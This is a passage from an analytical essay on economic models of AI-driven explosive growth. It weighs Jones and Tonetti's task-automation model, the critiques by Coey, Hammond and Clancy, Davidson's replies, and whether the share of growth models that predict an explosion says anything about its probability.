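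A sum this close to 1 makes the distant future very sensitive to the inputs. In their January version, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3, and growth in the baseline exploded. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises their February talk, in which they expected any explosion to be about 75 years away. In slides from May, Charles Jones showed growth of 13% in the fast version, for a year in which the March paper had just under 10%. The past-trend forecasts for the next few decades changed much less. Income in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January version and 13% above it in the March version. The paper was still marked preliminary in March, and Jones and Tonetti issued another version in November.

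Charles Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to the biographical note in 冷眸 (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article. Anthropic approached him after he had finished the article.

### How fast machines would have to take over

Jones and Tonetti's equations contain a simple rule for growth. If capital's share of income is steady, then approximately

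growth of output per worker = rate at which people improve + x/(1−σ)

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The last term is Erdil and Besiroglu's surge formula turned into a yearly rate. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it comes to 2.4%. That is close to the growth America has had, once one allows for small corrections.

For growth of 30% a year, x would have to be about 20%, more than ten times its average since 1950. Machines would then halve the number of tasks people do about every three or four years. The rule also applies for a while if people keep some tasks permanently. If the share of tasks that people do fell from today's 19% to 3%, output per worker would rise about fourteenfold, provided there were enough machines. That is growth of 2.7% a year if the change takes a century, and 30% a year if it takes ten years. A permanent weak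 link therefore rules out endless explosive growth but still allows a decade of it.

So the disagreement is largely about speed. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, but they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

### Objections to the slow path

Dominic Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI and that an economist could have written it ten years ago. Writing on 11 March about the January version, he lists five features that he thinks make the model's growth too slow.

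In the model, all research adds to a single stock of ideas that improves every task in fixed proportions. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards would be greatest. This looks like his strongest point, since growth in the model is slow because of a long tail of tasks that nobody makes a special effort to automate. A single stock of ideas also leaves no room for AI that speeds up AI research in particular. Coey also questions whether numbers estimated from the past forty years or more still hold. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would change the research equation.

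Coey would also add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. It is less clear that this would change much, because the model already lets machines replace people completely in any task they can do. A digital worker is one more kind of machine, and it helps with the bottlenecks only if it can do the hard tasks too. Finally, Coey suggests that people and AI might do the hard tasks together. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their own tasks by only 0.5% a year, a rate they chose by introspection. In the simulations where people keep 3% of tasks, this rate determines long-run growth. A rate of 0.5% would be too low if AI made nurses and electricians better at their jobs year after year.

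Jones and Tonetti do not seem to have answered Coey directly. Their revision of 29 March adds the version in which the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, which partly addresses his complaint about extrapolating from the past. The revised model still has a single stock of ideas and no research aimed at bottlenecks. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

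*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, attributes nearly all of the disagreement to robots. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may stay human for decades include calming a patient with dementia through a bad night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. The blogger thinks that putting those dates into the model would produce about the same forecast. The rule for x suggests that this is right, so the argument depends on a prediction about robotics that cannot be checked with growth theory.

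### Corn, computers and cars

Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy and found 30% growth very unlikely. He points out that in 2018 a single farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one machine. But farming has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent, so such gains hardly affect the total. The cost of computing has improved by more than 30% a year, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed over the same period. People still pay as much as ever for things that have not improved much, such as electricity, a trip across town, window repairs or treatment for a broken leg.

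His example of travel goes further, because it applies even if AI can do every task. A self-driving car replaces the driver but doesn't get passengers to their destination any sooner, and putting more of these cars on the road could slow everyone down. This is a problem for models in which doubling the number of AI workers and machines doubles output. To make travel many times better, somebody has to invent a much faster vehicle, which takes experiments as well as thought. If an AI needed a bigger particle collider to choose between its theories, it would have to wait years for the answer.

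He also thinks people would hold growth back. Growth of 30% a year would make aeroplanes, airports and pilots' skills worthless within a few years, and their owners would fight to stop it. Most of the world's people live in countries that have not managed to make full use of existing technology.

Davidson replied that very large gains are possible with little new infrastructure. Some people already spend more than $1 million a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to that level would raise output a hundredfold, equivalent to 30% growth a year for 18 years. AI systems could also learn medicine, law or teaching as well as the best human experts, and anyone could then run as many copies as they liked. These systems could guide ordinary workers through difficult jobs in real time, and later direct robots. Davidson accepts that the Baumol effect would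 eventually make such services a small part of the economy. But he argues that output could rise enormously before then, because expert work is so scarce now.

The reply is persuasive for advice and teaching, where a copy of a good expert is worth nearly as much as the original, but less so for the rest of a rich person's spending. Someone who spends $1 million a year uses a good part of it for houses in good locations and other people's attention, and AI cannot easily make more of either.

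### Whether people would want that much more

Another economist who reviewed the report made this point by looking at demand. When a country gets better at making refrigerators, families spend more on holidays, operations and classes rather than buying many more refrigerators, and productivity in those services is hard to raise. Overall productivity growth is an average across products, weighted by spending, so as spending shifts towards products with slow productivity growth, the average falls towards the rate of the slowest.

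In the reviewer's example, productivity grows by 50% a year for one product and 10% for another. If people initially spend equally on both and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, output growth starts at 30% and falls to about 17% after ten years and about 12% after twenty. The drag is strong but not immediate, since output still rises roughly sevenfold in the first decade.

People might also work less. If productivity grew by 30% a year and a third of the gain reached wages, pay would double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much by 35 and could retire. Productivity could then explode while output did not, because people would take the gains as free time. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) argues that economists almost always study how AI might raise productivity, and that few ask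 what people would want the extra productivity for.

When asked to assume that AI could replace people in all tasks, the reviewer put the probability of explosive growth at about zero for output and about 20% for productivity.

Davidson replied that average world income is about a sixth of the American level, so catching up alone would raise output sixfold. He added that countries competing for military power would still want more weapons as prices fell. The reviewer accepted both points. Because billions of people are still poor, the limits of demand might not matter for a long time, perhaps a century, although growth of 30% a year would reach them much sooner.

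Davidson and the reviewer disagreed about what the spending of the very rich shows. The reviewer pointed out that Jeff Bezos has about 60,000 times the reviewer's wealth but far fewer than 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Very rich people invest most of their income and spend much of the rest on things such as hand-made suits, which they value partly because the work is slow. Davidson answered that if everyone consumed what Bezos does, total consumption would still have risen thousands of times over. The reviewer agreed but said that productivity might have risen much less.

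Davidson then asked about robots that could build more robots without human help. He suggested that people might want only a few as servants but a great many for medical research. The reviewer agreed that demand for health may have no limit, but said that demand for butlers certainly has one. Davidson pointed out that people's working hours would no longer matter if robots did all the work. The reviewer said this was probably right in the end, but that people might then choose to own fewer machines.

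After these concessions, an estimate of about zero is hard to defend. The reviewer accepted that productivity might not level off until it reached 100 or 1,000 times today's level, which would allow many years of explosive growth if output rose proportionally. The demand argument gives a good reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but nobody in the exchange had evidence of when.

### What the evidence on elasticities can settle

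Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Economists have instead measured how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of such studies with an average of 0.3, along with recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates should be upper limits for σ, because they include cases where firms handed whole tasks to machines. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) concludes that machines would replace workers perfectly only at an elasticity far above existing estimates.

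Jones and Tonetti's other evidence comes from computers. If computing could easily replace other inputs, the economy should have spent a larger share of its income on computing as it got cheaper. Computers' share of income in private business rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while the number of transistors on a chip has grown by a factor of 50 million since the 1970s. This is good evidence that computing and other inputs have been complements, but weaker evidence about AI, because those computers could not do most of what people do. If a machine can do a person's whole job, fewer tasks need people, and that changes x whatever the value of σ.

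Uncertainty about x affects predicted growth more than uncertainty about the elasticity σ does. For σ between 0.2 and 0.5, the multiplier 1/(1−σ) in the rule for growth lies between 1.25 and 2, so an error in σ within that range changes predicted growth by a factor of 1.6 at most. Forecasts of x differ by a factor of ten or more, so better estimates of σ would narrow the disagreement only a little.

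Growth statistics will not settle the question soon either. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effect on American productivity still appears small and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Both slow automation and the early years of fast automation would produce that result. Repeated surveys of which tasks machines have taken over would be more informative, especially for physical and personal work. If x rose from 1.7% to 5% a year and stayed there, growth in output per worker would eventually reach about 7%, and the change could show up in the surveys well before it showed up in GDP.

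## The case that growth models cannot carry a forecast this far

Jones and Tonetti disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu about how fast machines will take over tasks, but all four assume that a growth model can turn that pace into a growth rate. Some critics doubt that assumption. Economists built these models to explain growth of about 2% a year, and the critics see little reason to trust the same equations at 20% or 30%.

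Samuel Hammond makes this case in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He considers Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's review useful as thought experiments but limited in method. Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, debated the same question with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection* (2023) and took the sceptical side. Instead of the usual 30% threshold, they considered growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more, which Clancy took to mean about 20% a year. If AI automates the vast majority of tasks, Besiroglu puts the chance of such growth at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

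Clancy thinks AI will very likely speed up growth, and Hammond thinks the speed-up could be dramatic. Both critics object to using growth models to predict how large it will be.

### Is the conclusion built into the assumption?

Hammond's bluntest criticism is that growth explodes in these models in an "assume a can-opener" fashion. The phrase comes from a joke about an economist stranded on a desert island with only tinned food, who assumes a can-opener. Once a modeller assumes that investment can buy workers, nearly every input can grow along with output, and the acceleration follows by algebra, but this doesn't show that AI will be able to replace workers.

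Hammond is right about that last point. The derivation of α + r > 1 uses no evidence about AI, so it gives no reason to think such AI is more likely. Several models may also give the same result only because they share the assumption.

But the conclusion of any deduction is already contained in its premises, and it can still inform someone who accepted the premises without seeing where they led. Many people can imagine a machine that does any job and still expect growth to stay near 2%, as it did after electricity and computers. The models give them a reason to think AI would be different. To keep both beliefs, they have to name something important that the models leave out.

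The explosion is also less automatic than Hammond suggests. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, growth stays well below 30% if AI workers are expensive. In Davidson's examples, it stays that low if land is scarce and machines improve slowly, or if people still have to make the goods. The models therefore add to the assumption by showing what else has to be true, such as how cheap the machines must be.

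### Do the forecasts rest on the AK model?

Hammond traces the forecasts mainly to the AK model, one of the simplest models of endogenous growth. Its production function is Y = AK, so output is proportional to capital and there are no diminishing returns. This requires the exponent on capital, α, to be exactly 1. If α is slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity. Hammond calls the predicted explosion a trivial consequence of this fragile setup.

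That fairly describes one of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments. When they hold technology constant in their calculation, output is proportional to the combined stock of AI workers and other machines, as in the AK model.

However, the knife-edge matters much less over decades than over centuries, because α has to equal exactly 1 only for exponential growth to be permanent. If α is slightly below 1, growth slows as capital accumulates, but it can stay explosive for a decade. For example, if α is 0.95, growth starts at 40% a year and nothing wears out, then growth takes about 16 years to fall to 30%. By then output has risen more than 200-fold. With α at 0.9, growth falls to 30% after seven or eight years, when output is about 13 times its starting level.

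Erdil and Besiroglu's research argument allows for diminishing returns to capital and to research, so it is not an AK argument. It works for any α above 0.68. Davidson makes the opposite charge, that steady growth usually depends on a knife-edge. Anton Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of Davidson's report, is not much impressed by the knife-edge argument. He writes that any theory with predictive power, such as Newton's physics, puts severe restrictions on the data. He thinks the test is whether the restrictions are plausible and fit the evidence.

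Hammond discusses the 0.68 threshold and replies that r will drift from 0.32 towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. He compares AI workers to migrant labourers in Qatar, who are so plentiful, he argues, that an extra one adds little. The comparison is loose, because an extra worker adds little when the number of buildings and machines stays the same, and in the model investors add those too. A falling r would still matter, because with α at 0.9, growth would stop accelerating once r fell below 0.10, less than a third of the current estimate. But disagreement about the value of r is no reason to abandon the model.

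### What a model can safely leave out

Clancy's main argument applies to any growth model. The economy is too complicated to model in full, so economists try to leave out only details that would not change the result. They can check those choices only against conditions they have observed. The further they take a model from those conditions, the more they should worry that something they left out would change the result.

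An appendix to Erdil and Besiroglu's review happens to contain a good example. Growth models usually treat investment as adding to the capital stock at once. Suppose that it takes effect after an average delay of T years. In an AK economy, the growth rate g then satisfies

g (1 + T g) = g₀

where g₀ is what growth would be without the delay.

| Growth with no delay | With a 3-year delay | With a 10-year delay |
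|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| 30% | 19% | 13% |

When the economy grows at 2%, a three-year delay lowers growth by a tenth of a percentage point, and an economist would be right to ignore the delay. At 30%, the same delay removes more than a third of the growth. Erdil and Besiroglu tested the effect of leaving out this delay, but Clancy is worried about simplifications that nobody has thought of.

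Clancy does suggest some possible bottlenecks. Crops take a season to grow, and a drug trial has to wait for the disease to progress. An AI that can learn a job only by doing it may collect data no faster than a human apprentice. Builders need planning permission, and doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. Some of the extra intelligence would also go into contests that produce nothing overall, such as advertising wars between rival products or fights over patents. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow growth together, though he doesn't think any one of these would prevent an explosion. He also expects that the products of sectors that escape the bottlenecks will become cheap, and that those sectors will shrink as a share of GDP.

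Besiroglu answered several of these points in detail. He argued that engineers with enough resources could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, watching it blow up and trying again a year later. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace some experiments with simulations. A scarce material would limit growth only if it were vital, hard to replace even with much better technology, and so scarce that nobody could increase its supply about tenfold. Much of this is speculative, as Clancy replied, but so are many of his bottlenecks. Growth models include neither the obstacles nor the ways around them, so they cannot show whether the obstacles would be overcome.

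The models also treat some quantities as constants when AI might change them. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed *GATE* for Epoch AI, considers its constant elasticity of substitution a significant limitation. An AI that handles routine tasks may at first make experienced staff more valuable, but later supervise or replace them. He suspects that many of the model's qualitative predictions would be fragile if the elasticity could change.

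Under the surge formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 at the present pace of automation adds about one percentage point to annual growth. If AI took over all but a tenth of tasks, output would rise 27-fold with a σ of 0.3, 100-fold with a σ of 0.5, and more than 2,000-fold with a σ of 0.7. Golub nonetheless recommends publishing the paper. Modelling has to start somewhere, he writes, and explicit formulas give people "a starting point to argue about".

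A growth model could describe the technology correctly and still give the wrong forecast for GWP, because GDP counts what people consume and invest in. Korinek imagines an island of humans that sells oil to an island of AIs and buys services from it. Output on the AI island nearly doubles every year, but human GDP grows only modestly because AI services are a small part of what the humans consume and their energy keeps getting more expensive. Korinek calls an AI take-off with a relatively stagnant human economy one of his central scenarios.

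### How far outside experience is 30%?

Besiroglu disputes that an explosion would be such a break with the past. Growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and several East Asian economies have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer countries. He and Erdil add that Chinese growth has reached 15% in single years, so 30% would be only twice that rate.

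Hammond answers that China started from a much lower base. He writes that a person can survive a car going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be deadly. Clancy accepts the earlier accelerations as a reason to give explosive growth some chance, but he notes that economists do not usually attribute any of those accelerations, or the Asian booms, to a sudden influx of intelligence.

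The historical cases make a high growth rate less outlandish, but they do little to test the models' central mechanism, because no economy has ever been able to buy workers by investing. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves advise against high confidence, partly because the forecast requires extrapolating this far.

### From one firm to the whole economy

Hammond also objects to the step from a single business to an economy. He imagines a pizzeria with increasing returns, where selling more pizza lets it spend more on better ways of making pizza. Eventually people tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and a better pizza recipe may not help make those. Cities have a similar limit. Talented people who move to New York make it more productive, but the places they leave lose out, and the city eventually gets too crowded.

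He quotes the economist Steven Bond-Smith, who writes that the "scale effect" in early growth models "is widely recognised as an error in aggregation". In those models, including Romer's, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the rate of technical progress. This is a serious fault, but Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, relies mainly on semi-endogenous models for his arguments about research, and Charles Jones developed those models to avoid it. In semi-endogenous models, doubling the number of researchers permanently raises the level of technology but only temporarily raises its growth rate.

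Hammond prefers newer models in which research spreads over a growing range of products. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by a hundred. If the number of products stays the same, each gets a hundred times as much research, but if that number also rises a hundredfold, each gets the same amount as before and improves no faster. The pizzeria example does not by itself show that research will be diluted in this way, because if pizza makers and hamburger makers both do more research, both improve, and returns can still increase for the economy as a whole. The feedback weakens only if new products keep absorbing the extra research.

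Davidson examined a model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which new firms enter at exactly the rate that keeps growth steady, so no parameter needs an exact value. But the number of firms has to grow faster than the population, even though many markets are becoming more concentrated. The model also implies that output would become infinite in finite time if a government banned new firms. Davidson finds both implications implausible, though he says the model slightly raises his expectation that long-run growth will be exponential.

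Hammond adds that the data do not show incomes rising just because a population is larger. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since countries copy one another's inventions. Davidson quotes Charles Jones as saying that Belgium's growth does not come mainly from ideas that Belgians had. A proper test would need economies that cannot share ideas.

If new products absorbed all the extra research, the research loop would stop accelerating growth. That would not affect Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with cheap AI workers, because it holds technology constant. But their calculation assumes that doubling all workers and machines doubles the economy's output, and the kind of crowding Hammond describes could make that false.

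### Which production function fits the past?

Economists have not agreed on a production function even for economies they can observe. Hammond thinks fitting growth models to historical data is often little more than curve fitting. As evidence, he quotes the economist David Deming on two papers about how much of the income gap between countries comes from differences in workers' skills. Deming writes that the answer is "somewhere between 0 and 100 percent", depending on what one assumes about the production function.

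Economists' disagreement about why Germany is richer than India is embarrassing for growth economics, but an explosion depends instead on whether doubling all the physical inputs would roughly double output, and whether investment could increase nearly all of them. The first condition is plausible under many production functions, since factories and their staff can be copied. The speed of growth and when it would pass 30% depend much more on the exact formula, so the disagreement is a better reason to doubt the predicted numbers than to doubt that growth would accelerate.

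Clancy ends up close to this view, though he is willing to use a model to explain the past. In his version of the task model, every year each research task takes 1% more hours because ideas get harder to find, while machines take over 1% of the tasks and free people to work on the rest. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks such models point to faster growth with advanced AI, "but that's about as far as I would take them".

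Hammond also makes his own forecast. He relies on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. That amount has rarely jumped, and in the United States it has done so only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity spread. Hammond expects AI to raise it again, which would speed up growth for a time before the percentage rate declined. He struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30%. But by his own standard, Philippon's model deserves no more trust than the models he criticises, because it was also fitted to past data and Hammond applies it to a technology unlike any in those data.

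### What follows for forecasts of steady growth

Doubt about the models counts against confident predictions in either direction. Davidson argues that someone who distrusts every growth model should not rule out another large rise in growth, because growth has risen a great deal in the past and we do not understand why. He calls this the ignorance story. Ruling out an explosion requires rejecting every theory that makes one plausible, which is hard to do without understanding what drives growth.

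Many economists have been far more confident than that. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Fitting bell curves to their answers gives a chance of explosive growth far below 1%. The survey did not ask about explosive growth or mention advanced AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

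More than a century of growth at about 2% is good evidence for steady growth, even without a theory, in an economy where people do most of the work. If AI replaces them, the old trend is as far outside its tested range as any model. The record therefore counts more against the forecast that growth will explode, because AI of that kind may not arrive, than against the claim that growth would explode if it did.

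Korinek warns against extrapolating any of the historical growth curves. Living things stayed microscopic for billions of years, and their maximum size then increased faster and faster until the dinosaurs. Anyone who extrapolated that trend would now expect animals tall enough to reach the moon. He would give some weight to steady growth continuing, some to the longer-term acceleration, and significant weight to neither pattern continuing.

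Clancy suggests that distrust of growth models should also lower expectations of AI. If intelligence were powerful enough to forecast a transformed world from equations and little data, a far more intelligent machine could probably remake that world. If it isn't, such a machine may achieve less than people expect. The analogy is interesting but not very strong, because AI systems could also run experiments and build things, and the argument from cheap AI workers requires only that they match people and be numerous.

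None of this produces a probability. Clancy based his 10% to 20% on his judgement about bottlenecks, and at the end of the debate Besiroglu called anything from 25% to 75% reasonable if AI can do what people do. Korinek thinks the models are most useful for identifying what to watch, which is whether the economy is moving towards increasing returns to the inputs it can accumulate. When he reviewed Davidson's report, he saw no clear sign in the data that technology had gradually become a better substitute for labour over the past two centuries.

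## Whether the share of models that explode measures the chance of an explosion

Growth models do not by themselves give the probability of an explosion, but people who expect one often mention how many models predict it. Davidson says that a wide range of models do so if capital can replace labour. Erdil and Besiroglu say that standard models "consistently predict explosive growth" in that case, and that this consistency strengthens the argument. The share of models that explode could be mistaken for the chance of an actual explosion.

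Neither work treats the share of models that explode as the probability of an explosion. If Erdil and Besiroglu did, they would have to call an explosion nearly certain once AI replaces labour, but they put the odds at about even. Davidson finds accelerating growth in nearly every model he adapts, yet he says only that the probability is above one third. Both works heavily discount the agreement among models, but whether they discount it enough depends on what the models have in common.

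### A census of the models

The October 2023 version of Trammell and Korinek's survey ends with a list of 25 scenarios, each pairing an assumption about AI with a long-run outcome. This is the closest thing to a complete list, though they left out some near-duplicates and warn that they have not considered every possibility. The table groups their scenarios. "Ever-faster growth" means that the growth rate rises without bound while output stays finite at any given time. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion and a finite-time singularity a Type II explosion.

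| Kind of model | Assumption about AI | Long-run outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and workers | Machines improve but replace workers poorly | No change | 1 |
| Machines and workers | Machines replace workers easily | Faster steady growth | 1 |
| Machines and workers | Machines replace workers easily and keep improving | Ever-faster growth | 2 |
| Two kinds of consumer goods | Computer-made goods become good substitutes for other goods | Faster steady growth | 1 |
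| Machines, workers and land | Machines replace workers perfectly; other inputs can partly replace land | Faster steady growth | 2 |
| Machines, workers and land | Machines replace workers perfectly; nothing replaces land well | No change | 1 |
| Robot building | Robots can replace people in building robots | Faster steady growth | 1 |
| Robot building | Robots replace people poorly in building robots | Higher level of output | 1 |
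| Saving | Better machines make it worthwhile to save | Faster steady growth | 1 |
| Saving | Robots lower the wages that people save from | Lower level of output | 1 |
| Many tasks | Machines take over more and more tasks, which are complements | Faster steady growth | 2 |
| Many tasks | Machines take over more and more tasks, which are not complements | Ever-faster growth | 2 |
| Learning by doing | Automation strengthens the feedback from production to ideas | Faster steady growth (moderate feedback), singularity (strong) | 2 |
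| Research | Machines do research | Faster steady growth (weak feedback), ever-faster growth (intermediate), singularity (strong) | 3 |
| Combining old ideas | AI multiplies the number of discoveries | Faster steady growth | 1 |
| Combining old ideas | AI makes researchers better at searching huge numbers of combinations | Singularity | 1 |
| Incentives to innovate | AI makes new products easier to copy | Slower growth | 1 |
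| Goods and research | Machines replace people in both | Singularity | 1 |

Growth accelerates without limit in nine of the 25 scenarios, or 36%, and four of those nine end in a singularity. In another eleven, growth settles at a higher steady rate. The remaining five bring no lasting rise in growth. So most scenarios on this list (20 of 25) predict faster growth, but fewer than half predict an explosion.

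The share changes a good deal with what one counts:

| What one counts | Total | Growth accelerates without limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios in the 2023 survey | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| Only those where machines can replace workers in making goods | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Published works that the survey cites for its scenarios | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| All scenarios in the 2025 revision of the survey | 12 | 6 | 50% |
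| Models that Davidson adapts, with machines as perfect substitutes for workers | 9 | 8 | 89% |

When Trammell and Korinek revised the survey in September 2025, they regrouped much the same literature into 12 scenarios, and the share rose from 36% to 50%. Part of the rise comes from merging rows, and the rest has an economic reason. In the revision, they argue that once machines can replace workers, a shortage of labour no longer holds machines back, so companies will put their effort into improving machines. Several scenarios then change from steady to accelerating growth.

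Davidson's share (89%) is much higher than Trammell and Korinek's (38%) partly because he asks a narrower question. He assumes perfect substitution and plausible parameter values, and in nearly all his models technology keeps improving. Trammell and Korinek's 13 scenarios with replaceable workers include some in which technology stands still, land runs short or saving collapses. Neither choice is wrong, but the two shares can't both be the probability of an explosion.

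Rows can also apply to very different ranges of parameter values. The 2025 table has two rows for an economy where machines do both production and research. One always leads to a singularity and the other does not, so counting rows gives a share of one half. But the row without a singularity applies only if natural resources limit production and machines contribute very little to research. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5%. With that share, and with ideas getting harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, a singularity requires an exponent on machines in the research equation of only about 0.15, compared with 1 if research were fully automated.

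Even a well-designed count would measure the wrong event. "Faster steady growth" includes the case where machines take over research but people still have to make the goods. With population growth of 1% a year, technical progress then rises from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year, which hardly anyone would notice. The same label covers an economy where machines do all the work, land earns 5% of income and technology improves at a rate set outside the model. Growth there is 20 times the rate of technical progress, up from 1.5 times before automation, so technical progress of 1.5% a year would give growth of 30%. That meets the definition of explosive growth, even though growth doesn't accelerate in the long run. In some models where growth does accelerate, it takes more than a century to reach 30%.

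### Why economists write the models they write

The share of growth models that produce an explosion doesn't measure the chance of one, because the models aren't a random sample like the voters in a poll. Economists write a model because it explains a known fact, because they can solve it, or because its result is surprising enough to publish.

For most of the history of growth theory, economists have tended to neglect cases in which growth explodes, so the literature understates how often growth models can produce explosions. Trammell and Korinek attribute this neglect to a widespread norm of studying only cases in which long-run growth is roughly constant. They point out that even Aghion and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion more seriously than most, spend less time on the case in which machines easily replace researchers, partly because growth then explodes.

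Trammell and Korinek's selection of works is biased in the opposite direction. They looked for ways AI could transform growth, and some of the works they cite contain a model that allows an explosion but never discuss that possibility. There is no reason to think the two biases cancel.

### Five models with one condition

Davidson's list includes three models of very long-run growth. Michael Kremer's explains world population since one million BC, Charles Jones's explains birth rates and the Industrial Revolution, and David Roodman's fits world output since 10,000 BCE. They have different equations and different purposes, and Davidson gives a separate condition for acceleration in each. Roodman's, for example, is

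α > −φ/(1−φ)

where φ measures how existing technology affects research, and α is the combined exponent on capital and labour. In the notation of the research equation, 1−φ is β, and λ is 1 in Roodman's model. The right-hand side is therefore (β−1)/β, which equals 1 − r. So the condition is α + r > 1.

If α stands for the exponent on everything that rises with output, Kremer's and Jones's conditions reduce to the same inequality. So do the condition in Erdil and Besiroglu's research argument and the one Trammell and Korinek derive for an economy where machines work in both production and research.

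All five models rely on the research equation, so any reason to doubt that it would still hold after automation is a reason to doubt all of them, even though a count treats them as five models that agree. Erdil and Besiroglu treat the objections to explosive growth as correlated, and the same reasoning applies to the models that predict it.

### Weighing models instead of counting them

To get from models to a probability, one has to ask how likely each model is to describe the economy after AI has replaced labour. Call that probability w, and call the chance of explosive growth if the model is right p. Then

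P(explosion, if AI replaces labour) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₀p₀

The weights sum to 1, and w₀ is the probability that no existing model is even roughly right. The formula works only if the models exclude one another, so variants of one mechanism have to share a single weight. Multiplying the result by the probability that such AI arrives gives the unconditional chance of an AI-driven explosion.

Suppose that economists have written ten models. In nine, robots and research reinforce each other and growth explodes. In the tenth, weak links hold growth down. The numbers in this table are invented:

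| What governs growth after automation | Weight | Chance of explosion | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and research reinforce each other | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Weak links hold growth down | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Something that no model includes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.44 |

The share of models that explode is 90%, but the chance of an explosion is 44%. Now suppose economists publish ninety more variants of the robot model, with other tax systems, other ways of saving or several countries, and growth explodes in every one. The share rises to 99%, but the chance of an explosion is still 44%, because 99 variants now share the same total weight of 40%, and each variant's weight falls from about 4.4% to 0.4%.

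The new papers could raise the total slightly. The chance in the first row is 0.9 rather than 1 because some untested detail might prevent the explosion. If the ninety variants ruled out every such detail, that chance would rise to 1 and the total to 48%. Raising the total much further would require evidence that the robot mechanism is more likely than weak links to govern the economy, which another variant of the robot model does not provide.

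Davidson bases his own estimate largely on a judgement about credibility. He thinks it about 75% likely that growth in the number of people, and so of researchers, explains the steady growth of the past century, as semi-endogenous models hold, and he gives reasons for this view. The agreement of other theories plays only a small part in his estimate.

### Counting parameter values

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to take a single model and ask how much of the plausible range of its parameters leads to an explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu use this kind of language when they say that models with constant returns predict explosive growth for "a substantial fraction of plausible parameter values". That is a fair reason not to rule out an explosion, but the fraction has no definite size.

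If an economy has automated part of its work, so that α is 0.6, and λ is 1, acceleration requires r above 0.4. Since r is 1/β, β must be below 2.5. If we know only that β lies between 0.5 and 5, then r lies between 0.2 and 2.

| Belief spread evenly over | Whole range | Part that explodes | Chance of explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 44% |
| r | 0.2 to 2 | 0.4 to 2 | 89% |
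| The logarithm of either | as above | as above | 70% |

Every row uses the same model, range and condition. The answers differ because an even spread over β gives the values between 0.5 and 1 a ninth of the probability, while an even spread over r gives those same values more than half. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand drew attention to this kind of problem in 1889. Spreading belief evenly over the logarithm gives the same answer for β and r, but nothing in economics implies that this scale is the right one either.

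The limits of the range are just as arbitrary. Raising the upper limit for β to 10 lowers the first chance from 44% to 21%, but the second only from 89% to 84%. An estimate of β is more informative than any of these calculations. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 3, which is outside the values that produce an explosion when α is 0.6. The best available estimate therefore points to no explosion at that α, even though two of the three methods make one look likely.

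With full automation and an α of 0.9, acceleration requires only that β be below 10. Every value from 0.5 to 5 meets this condition, so all three methods give 100%. The claim that growth would eventually accelerate is therefore much more robust for full automation than for partial automation.

### What robustness can show

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how strongly agreement among imperfect models supports a conclusion. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) began the debate by arguing that no model of a complicated system can be general, realistic and precise at once. Levins, a biologist, suggested studying a question with several models that simplify in different ways but share a central biological assumption. If the models agree, their result probably does not depend on any one simplification. In his words, "our truth is the intersection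 of independent lies". One of his examples of such a result was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions.

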